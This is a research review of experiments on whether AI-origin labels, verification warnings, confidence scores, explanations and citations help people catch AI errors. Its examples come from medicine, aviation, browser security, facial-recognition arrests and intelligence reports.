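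The study did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it did not measure whether people could tell them apart. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by asking 300 people without medical training to judge doctors' answers and AI answers that physicians had rated accurate or inaccurate. The participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were willing to follow them. Many readers evidently can't tell good medical advice from bad by reading it. A label can make such readers more cautious, but they would need other evidence to know which answers to doubt.

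In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues tested the effect of a source label on 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists. The physicians diagnosed patients from chest X-rays, and each case came with advice, which was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice (*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, 2022), but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system.

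The radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when they thought AI had produced it, while the other physicians did not. Yet the supposed source had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate whether they attributed it to AI or to a person. The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not make them less likely to be misled by errors they attributed to AI, even though they had the X-ray in front of them. This fits the earlier finding that even very experienced radiologists often followed false suggestions from a supposed AI.

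### News headlines and policy arguments

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested the label "AI-generated" on news headlines in two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false, and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false".

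The second experiment helps explain the distrust. People assumed that AI had written a labelled headline entirely by itself, with no human supervision. Readers who assume the same of a labelled police report may distrust it too much if AI only tidied one paragraph.

A label may have even less effect on arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of the readers who saw an authorship label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect their views,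 how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

One possible reason for the difference is that readers can judge an argument by its reasoning, but often have little besides the source to go on when they judge a bare headline. An intelligence assessment contains both arguments and bare statements. An AI label might make a commander more doubtful of the sentence "two launchers moved overnight" without making the argument built on it any less convincing to them.

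### What happens to items without a label

Readers can also draw conclusions from the absence of a label. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed this for fact-checking warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one experiment, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. Another group, who saw warnings on some of the false headlines, were willing to share 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without, apparently because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

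Those warnings marked headlines as false, which is a much stronger claim than an origin label makes. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) found a similar side effect with labels on AI-generated images, in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. When an AI image had a label, people found the accompanying claim less credible, whether it was true or false. And when other images had labels, people found false claims illustrated by human-made images more credible.

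Some extra trust in unlabelled items can be reasonable. In the earlier example of 1,000 intelligence reports, 2% of those involving AI and 1% of the others were seriously wrong. If every report involving AI has a label, a reader should lower their estimate of the risk in an unlabelled report from 1.4% to 1%.

But suppose that 100 of the AI reports lose their labels when staff officers copy the text into slides. A reader who still assumes that unlabelled text comes from people will put the risk at 1%, although for these 100 items it is 2%. Labelling has made the reader less careful with the AI content that lost its label. An organisation that starts labelling therefore has to find out how many AI items circulate without a label, which it can't do by testing only labelled items.

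### From the public to trained operators

The public's distrust of labelled headlines and medical answers may not carry over to operators. A person reading a headline in a survey may have little more than a general opinion of AI to go on. An analyst who uses the same software every day has seen it succeed and fail, and may also have orders to use it. Consistent with this, the cadets responded to how well tested the source was and hardly at all to whether it was AI. For operators too, the label "AI" may mean little until they know how reliable the system is.

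The finding that source labels don't improve discernment seems more likely to carry over. The physicians in Gaube's study were trained and had the original images, yet they did no better with wrong advice when they thought it came from AI. This is one experiment with one kind of task, but none of the studies of laypeople gives reason to expect a better result from a label that states only the source.

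Professionals may also distrust machines too much. In work by Logg and colleagues, experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. A summary of a talk by Logg, published by the research company NSI, says these forecasters were national security professionals. A label that made such people even more sceptical would probably make their forecasts worse. Analysts who already accept most of what a chatbot writes could benefit from the same label, so its effect may differ between offices in the same agency.

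Cadets and trainee officers are only a partial substitute for serving analysts and commanders. They are young, they volunteered for a short exercise, and no lives depended on their choices. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers, who may react differently.

Checking was also easier than in intelligence work, as it was in the automation-bias experiments, because cadets had a guide to the aircraft and physicians had the X-ray on the screen. Readers of headlines and policy messages mostly judged the text on its own. These experiments show how a label changes people's opinion of an item, but they can't show whether it would make an analyst track down the original intercept.

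## Do warnings and instructions to verify change what people do?

Readers who see an origin label have to work out for themselves that checking might be wise, whereas a warning such as "verify before use" is an explicit instruction to check. Psychologists who study warnings on chemicals, machines and medicines usually divide the response into steps. A person has to notice the warning, understand what to do, believe that it applies to their case, and act on it, which must not take more effort or expense than they can manage.

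Some readers drop out at each step between seeing a warning and checking the information, and these losses multiply. As an invented example, suppose 80% of readers notice the warning on an intelligence report, 90% of those understand it, 70% of those think the report might really be wrong, and half of those have the time and access to check. Only about 25% of readers then check anything. If the warning were printed in red and everybody noticed it, this would rise to about 32%. If the check were instead made so easy that 90% of the willing readers could do it, it would rise to about 45%. Organisations tend to spend their effort on wording and colour, which affect only the early steps.

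### Pairs, training and the word "Verify"

The closest direct test is an experiment with the word "Verify" that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Of the 144 students, 48 did the simplified flying task alone and 96 did it in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Skitka also varied the training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. A third group received the same order, along with an explanation that people rely too much on automated aids, a description of omission and commission errors, and advice on avoiding them.

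| Change | Effect on omission errors | Effect on commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a pair | None | None |
| "Verify" on the screen | None | None |
| Order to verify | None | No significant effect: 3.31 of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training |
| Training about automation bias | None | Fewer: 2.59 of 6 |

Students ordered to verify still followed more than half of the wrong instructions. Those who had also learned about automation bias followed 43%, compared with 64% after ordinary training. Learning about the bias may have persuaded them that they too were likely to be fooled, which an order doesn't do. It may also have revealed what the experimenters were measuring.

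It makes sense that nothing reduced omission errors, because the word "Verify" appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, and omission errors occur when it gives none.

Students missed about 31% of the unannounced events on average. The result for pairs is more surprising, because two people who missed events independently at that rate would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilots pressed the buttons. People often try less hard when they share responsibility for a task, so a second signature on an AI-drafted report may add much less protection than it seems.

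Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues then tried bias training and on-screen prompts with professional aircrews in a flight simulator. They reported in 2001 that neither had a detectable effect, although training had been the one measure that helped students. The students did their task straight after the training, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last for months. The crews were also about as prone to automation bias as pilots flying alone, but that comparison is weak because it relies on an earlier study.

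### Warnings that people stop noticing

The most direct evidence on habituation comes from computer security. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and then kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance between viewings held people's attention better.

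The brain needs less effort to recognise a picture it has seen before, so weaker visual activity doesn't prove that somebody is ignoring a warning. In a later study, Vance and colleagues therefore also measured behaviour, recording for three weeks how people responded to warnings about the privacy permissions of apps they were installing on their phones. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings varied in appearance. In the same study, scans over a five-day working week showed that attention partly recovered overnight.

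An analyst who sees the same border on 50 products a day is at least as likely to become habituated to it as these volunteers were. An agency could vary the border, but then readers might not recognise it as the official mark. Varying it also wouldn't make the warning more informative, so an analyst who notices it each time may still reasonably decide that it isn't worth acting on.

Some computer warnings work in ordinary use. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with 33% of Firefox's. Certificate warnings often appear because a harmless site is set up badly. Firefox's warning looked different and took more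 clicks to dismiss, and the browser could remember an exception, so users didn't have to see the same warning on every visit.

These browser warnings all interrupt the user, who can easily comply by leaving the page. A commander who reads "verify before use" on a report has no such easy option. Disregarding the report may let a real weapons shipment through, and checking it may take an hour of someone else's time.

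### Alert fatigue

Doctors who prescribe by computer receive warnings about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Clinicians use the term "alert fatigue" for the loss of attention caused by too many alerts. It includes both habituation and a more deliberate judgement that most alerts are useless.

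That judgement is often right. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts for outpatients. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug safely. If the sample is representative, prescribers wrongly overrode roughly a quarter of all the alerts, about half the raw override rate.

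The number of alerts matters too. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that they became less likely to accept a reminder as they received more of them, especially when many were repeats about the same patient. Busy clinicians with complicated patients tend to receive more reminders, so it's hard to separate the effect of alerts from that of workload. But if an organisation puts a warning on everything AI helped produce, its staff will see many repeated warnings, and these clinicians were least likely to accept reminders under similar conditions.

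### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

A disclaimer under a chatbot's answer is meant to prompt the user to check it elsewhere. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw either good or bad advice from GPT-4o, chosen at random, and answered again. For about 100 participants, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

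On the logic questions, the reminder reduced over-reliance without reducing justified reliance. When advice conflicted with their own answer, participants followed wrong advice 56% of the time without the reminder and 44% with it, and correct advice 66% of the time without the reminder and 71% with it. The ratio of the correct-advice rate to the wrong-advice rate, which measures how selectively people follow advice, rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

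This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The rise in the ratio was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this kind, covering three interventions and several ways of scoring the estimates, and this was the only significant one. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 significant results.

In the jar task, the reminder's effect looked more like general distrust. Participants who saw the reminder almost completely adopted bad estimates 21% of the time, compared with 32% for those who didn't see it. But they also adopted good estimates less often (39% compared with 47%), although this second difference could easily be due to chance.

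The researchers had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so nobody could follow the reminder, and any benefit must have come from thinking about the question again. Rethinking can work for a logic puzzle, where all the evidence is on the page, but not for a claim about a ship's cargo. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade with repetition.

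Other experiments have found less benefit from general disclaimers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use chatbots for tasks and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the experiments it covers, Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the notice made no difference to how much diagnostic advice they took. Spearing and colleagues used an intervention focused on sources to make people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI influenced them as much as before.

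Blanchard and colleagues also point out that nearly all of these studies measure whether people follow the advice, while few measure whether people check it. A null result therefore doesn't show which step failed. The medical students may not have seen the notice, or they may have looked for an error and not found it.

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them isn't a good substitute for measuring what they do. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short passages about finance, health and AI and rated the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top, and 3.12 for passages that had no disclaimer. The differences were not statistically significant.

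One of Todkar's respondents said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. We can't tell from one comment in a small survey how common this reaction is, but a warning could plausibly fail this way at the step of belief. Readers may take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty and then trust the particular answer more.

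### "Not a positive identification"

US police have used strongly worded warnings on AI-surfaced information for years. Facial-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns the people who look most similar. The reports officers receive often carry a warning that a match is only an investigative lead, and Detroit police had such a report when they arrested the wrong man.

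In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the state of Michigan, ran a still from the surveillance video through the state's software and picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of possible matches. The New York Times reported in 2020 that her report carried the words "This document is not a positive identification" in bold capitals at the top. The document also stated that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

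Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had seen the theft only on the surveillance video that Coulson took the still from. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The warning was prominent and easy to understand, and police did hold a line-up before the arrest. An officer could have read the warning in full and believed that the line-up satisfied it. But the contractor could only say whether Williams resembled the man in the video, and the software had already selected him for that resemblance. Police could have asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft. He had posted a video from his car at around that time, which would have been independent evidence.

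A match is unusually hard to test by looking at faces. The St. Louis system searches more than 250,000 mug shots. Suppose one person in 50,000 looks enough like the attacker to fool an officer or a witness. The database would then contain about five such people even if the attacker wasn't in it, and the software is built to find them. An officer therefore learns very little by agreeing that the faces look alike, or by getting a witness to agree.

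The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) shows that the problem went well beyond Detroit. Reporters identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated the matches. Fifteen of those departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

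St. Louis's policy warned that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. Detectives still built a case against Christopher Gatlin from a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The victim had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He first put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man, but chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release, before prosecutors dropped the charges.

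Gatlin's lawyer later asked the lead detective in court whether he believed this had been a reliable way to identify a suspect, and he answered, "I do not." He evidently understood the problem by then, so clearer wording might not have changed much. The Post reports that the detectives had struggled for months to find a suspect, and they may simply have wanted the match to be right.

The Post's findings show that officers in many departments could disregard the warning and still obtain an arrest, but they don't prove that the disclaimers had no effect. Reporters counted departments with at least one such arrest, not the share of matches that led to one. They also had no comparable group of officers who received matches without a disclaimer, and such officers might have made even more unsupported arrests. Officers may have dropped many weak matches because of the warning, and these would rarely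 appear in arrest records.

One reason is that the warning often didn't reach the people who could have stopped them. In the complaint against Gatlin, police wrote only that he "has been identified", not how. Mitha Nandagopalan, an attorney at the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who seek a warrant this way are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". In a case described by the ACLU of Georgia, a bank investigator wrote to police in two Maryland counties that a suspect had been "recognized" as a woman who lived in Oklahoma. Detectives compared the photographs themselves but didn't try to find out whether she had been anywhere near Maryland. Social media posts tagged with her location would have shown that she was in Oklahoma.

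### From a warning to a rule

In February 2023, three years after Williams's arrest, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking based on a facial-recognition match and a photo line-up. Prosecutors dropped that case too. The police chief then announced that officers could no longer put a person in a photo line-up based only on a match.

In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence on a suspect identified by AI before they seek an arrest warrant. A line-up that simply follows a match doesn't meet this requirement. The police also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which they had used it to obtain a warrant. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that prohibits using a match as the only basis for probable cause.

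These rules use almost the same idea as the old disclaimer, that a match isn't enough for an arrest. But an officer now has to produce something beyond the match before taking the next step, and a supervisor or judge can refuse permission if it is missing. That works only if the supervisor or judge knows that the case began with a match. When the Post published its findings, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose this.

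### When a warning is rare and specific

Most of this evidence concerns bad warnings. The word "Verify" appeared on every instruction, ChatGPT's notice is the same under every answer, and many drug alerts are irrelevant to the patient. A warning that appears rarely and identifies a specific problem might work much better.

Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) found some support for this at two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One hospital sorted its alerts into tiers by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other showed every alert the same way. For moderately severe interactions, doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. The tiers seem to have helped, although 29% is still low and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

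Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks more useful than reminding them that it can fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the situations where an AI system performed badly. These descriptions improved people's detection of errors and their reliance on the system in three kinds of task.

The earlier example of 400 AI reports, 8 of them seriously wrong, illustrates the possible gain for intelligence work. If all 400 carry a warning, each marked report has a 2% chance of being seriously wrong. Suppose the agency instead warned only about the 20 reports whose central claim has no citation to an underlying record, and 5 of the 8 errors were among them. Each marked report would then have a 25% chance of being seriously wrong, which is enough to keep checking worthwhile. The other three errors would be among the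 380 unmarked reports, which readers might then trust too much.

To give such a warning, the software only has to detect a missing citation, which is much easier than knowing which claims are false. On the report about the Chinese ship, the warning might have read "No source record cited for the claim about nuclear components". Officials would have known to question that claim and ask the analyst for the source record. But a chatbot can invent a citation or cite a record that doesn't support the claim, so somebody would still have to open the record.

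The agency could also block the report's release until the analyst had supplied the record. Required steps like this can change behaviour far more than advice, but they also stop people who are right. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an almost unavoidable alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians who saw the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

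## Do confidence scores, explanations and sources help more than a plain label?

An origin label looks the same on a correct report and a false one. Confidence scores, explanations and sources differ from item to item, so they could help an operator decide which items to check. Sources could also make checking faster.

### What a calibrated score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, nine in ten items marked 90% should be correct. Nobody can judge calibration from a single item, because about one in ten items marked 90% will be wrong even if the scores are calibrated.

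In an invented example, a system sends an analyst 1,000 vehicle detections, each marked with one of three confidence scores. The analyst accepts everything marked 95% and checks the rest.

| Score shown | Items | Errors if the scores are calibrated | Errors if the scores are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 | 120 |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 105 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 50 |

The analyst checks the same 400 items either way, but 30 errors get through unchecked with calibrated scores and 120 with inflated ones. Skipping items marked 95% may be sensible given the scores shown, if a check is worth making only when the chance of an error is above 10%. But with inflated scores, one in five of those items is wrong, so the analyst should be checking them too. The analyst is unlikely to find this out because they never open those items.

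Inflated scores can still help an analyst decide what to check first. In the example, the true error rate rises from 20% to 35% to 50% as the score falls, so an analyst with time for only 100 checks should begin with the lowest scores. If the system instead gave all 1,000 items a score of 87% and 130 were wrong, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the analyst choose between items. An organisation therefore has to test both whether the scores match actual error rates and whether wrong items tend to get lower scores than correct ones.

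Modern AI models often produce poorly calibrated scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had this problem with a model that classified reviews, and corrected its scores using a separate set of reviews with known answers. A hospital can often do the same once biopsy results arrive. An intelligence agency may never learn what a ship was carrying, so it may have too few known answers for a correction. The correction can also stop working when conditions change, such as when an agency tests a detector on summer pictures and then uses it in snow.

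### Soldiers and a combat-identification aid

A simpler display gives one reliability figure for the whole system. Canadian researchers tested this with an aid meant to prevent soldiers from shooting their own side, and Bryant (2009) summarises the project in *Combat Identification (15au)*. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

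How a soldier should treat a target that doesn't reply depends on how often such targets are enemies. If the soldier considers shooting a friend five times as bad as letting an enemy go, they should fire only if the odds that the target is an enemy are better than five to one. If 80% of the targets that don't reply are enemies, the odds start at four to one, so a fairly weak further sign is enough. If only half are enemies, the odds start at one to one, and the soldier needs a sign that is more than five times as common among enemies as among friends.

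The researchers worked out the ideal readiness to shoot in this way and compared it with what participants did. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands published the first experiment in 2009. Twenty-four people played a soldier with an aid whose reliability varied. The half who were told how reliable it was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. According to Bryant, participants generally had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves.

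This result comes from a small simulation, but it is better evidence for showing a reliability figure than any experiment has provided for a plain origin label. All the participants knew that a machine was advising them, and the figure still changed what they did. Similarly, West Point cadets responded more to how well a source had been tested than to whether it was AI.

A later experiment in the same project compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants became better at telling enemies from friends when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the target's identification than when it showed the two separately. A commander might likewise make better use of a reliability figure next to the sentence about two launchers than of one in an annex.

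### Pilots and changing confidence

A single reliability figure can't show when a system is performing unusually badly, but a display of its current confidence can. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested such a display in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence as it changed.

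The pilots given changing confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Reversing can be vital because ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses.

This is some of the most encouraging evidence for a reliability display, because the participants were professionals and the display improved the outcome, not just their opinions of the aid. But the pilots could also check whether the aid was right by feeling and seeing how the aircraft responded. A commander who acts on a false report about a ship's cargo gets no such feedback until the boarding party opens the hold.

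### Scores on individual predictions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores for individual predictions. They asked 72 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants gave their own answer first, then chose whether to use the AI's. Some were told how many times out of ten the model was correct for similar people. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated.

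The confidence scores had the intended effect on trust. Participants who saw them used the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. Participants without scores used it about equally often at every level. But the scores did not make the final answers significantly more accurate.

The reason seems to be that participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so when they rejected a doubtful prediction, they replaced it with a guess that was, on average, slightly worse. Overall, they were right 65% of the time by themselves, compared with 75% for the AI.

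This suggests that a low score is most useful when it prompts the operator to get more evidence. Suppose an AI detection has a 60% chance of being right, an analyst's own impression has a 55% chance, and a picture from a second sensor would settle the question 95% of the time. The analyst should open the second picture rather than simply overrule the software. Zhang and colleagues' participants couldn't get more evidence, so the experiment can't show whether scores would lead people to seek it.

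### When the AI gives reasons

Developers often hope explanations will expose an AI's mistakes, because a reader may notice that the reasoning makes no sense. Bansal and colleagues tested this by recruiting 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

People working alone judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly, and the AI alone got 84% right. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score got 89% right. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most, they got 88% right. Adding explanations to the score didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either. We can't tell from this experiment how much the score helped, because no group saw the AI's answer without it.

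For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, people did better with explanations when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to see.

The AI could not produce good explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. This makes the logic questions the closest match to a chatbot's written answer, since a fluent language model can also argue well for a wrong answer.

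Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since they still had to find the right answer. Still, in the logic task, 63% of people who received this kind of explanation found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the score. An organisation that asks its staff which display they prefer may therefore choose one that doesn't reduce errors.

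### Heat maps on medical images

In medicine, many explanations are heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons saw the three versions in sequence, so part of the improvement might come from looking at the scans again.

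In the experiment on acute respiratory failure described earlier, Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from the biased model. One of its biases was to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps could reveal such a bias by highlighting parts of the chest X-ray unrelated to pneumonia, such as bone.

Clinicians who used the biased model were right about 64% of the time with the heat maps and about 62% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The maps often gave clinicians a reason to doubt the model, but to benefit, they had to look at the map, recognise that the highlighted area was irrelevant, and then make the diagnosis themselves. Time and training might make this easier, but clinicians under pressure would probably do no better than those in the study.

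### Explanations that make checking possible

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld account for these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) by arguing that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A heat map shows what influenced a model's diagnosis of pneumonia, but a doctor can't use it to confirm the diagnosis.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI draws its proposed path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the AI found it. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

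An AI that is usually wrong could still be useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%. If the AI's explanations always reveal whether it is right, the person can accept its correct answers and classify the other 90% of images alone. Their expected accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. This calculation by Fok and Weld leaves out the time spent checking, which a gain of two percentage points would rarely justify.

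*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. They had advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no notable difference in small and medium-sized ones, where people could find the exit without too much effort. Paths that were easier to follow helped more than harder ones, such as a written list of turns. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so over-reliance isn't inevitable.

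The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because the AI's path went through a wall whenever it was wrong, so anyone who followed the path carefully would find the mistake. A chatbot's explanation of a false claim about a ship may contain no visible error.

Fok and Weld also compiled a table of 29 tests of explanations. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when shown just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and knowing which studies had succeeded could have swayed their judgment. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

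By this argument, showing the evidence in an intelligence report is more useful than describing the model's reasoning. If the system marks a ship as suspicious and gives its owner, route and flag as reasons, the reader still doesn't know what is on board. A quotation from the ship's manifest, with a link to the page, gives the reader something to check.

It is much harder to help readers verify a negative claim. If a chatbot writes that no intercept mentions weapons, citing one intercept can't prove this, and the reader would have to search the whole collection. Fok and Weld point out a similar limit with mazes, where one path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through.

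### Uncertainty in a chatbot's answer

Language models can express doubt in words as well as numbers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions with the help of a supposed AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

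Expressions of doubt help only if a model uses them more often when it is wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely.

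This is a problem for AI-drafted reports because a standard format usually favours confident prose. The chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship might have contained a hedge that disappeared when the analyst asked AI to turn it into a report, but no published account indicates whether it did.

Highlighting can direct the reader to a doubtful passage. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with ordinary web search for choosing between cars. People relied too much on the chatbot when it gave wrong information, but they noticed far more of its mistakes when colours showed its confidence in each piece of information.

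The software has to highlight the right words, though. In an experiment on computer code, Vasconcelos and other colleagues tested two methods of highlighting with 30 programmers. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the words they were most likely to change were highlighted. Highlighting the words to which the model had assigned a low probability was no better than no highlighting. A model may assign a low probability to "lorry" because it could also have written "truck", so a highlight based on this probability could send an analyst to a harmless choice of words and leave a false number unmarked.

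Longer explanations can also help experts. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 physicians diagnosed cases from radiological images. Some worked alone, while others saw a language model's diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step group was the most accurate. This fits the argument about verifiability, because a physician can check the image for the features described in the explanation. But higher average accuracy doesn't show that the explanations made physicians better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

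### Citations that readers don't open

A citation is the most obvious way to make a chatbot's claim verifiable. It can point to the evidence for one sentence, whereas the source attributes in clinical software describe a model as a whole. Opening the original record and comparing it with the claim counts as independent verification, even though AI chose the record.

In another experiment, with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its correct and its incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when they were given sources or when an explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions suggests that at least some participants read the explanations critically.

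Citations can also make people trust an answer more than they should. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. A citation therefore seems to work partly as a sign of quality, like the familiar layout of the report on the Chinese ship.

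Most people rarely open citations in everyday use. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many searches don't need checking, and analysts should check more than people looking up a recipe. But the figure suggests that an organisation can't assume its staff will open sources just because it provides them.

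The sources may also fail to support the text. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) checked medical answers from several language models. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a doctor can't verify it from the cited page. Newer models may do better, so an organisation should test the one it uses.

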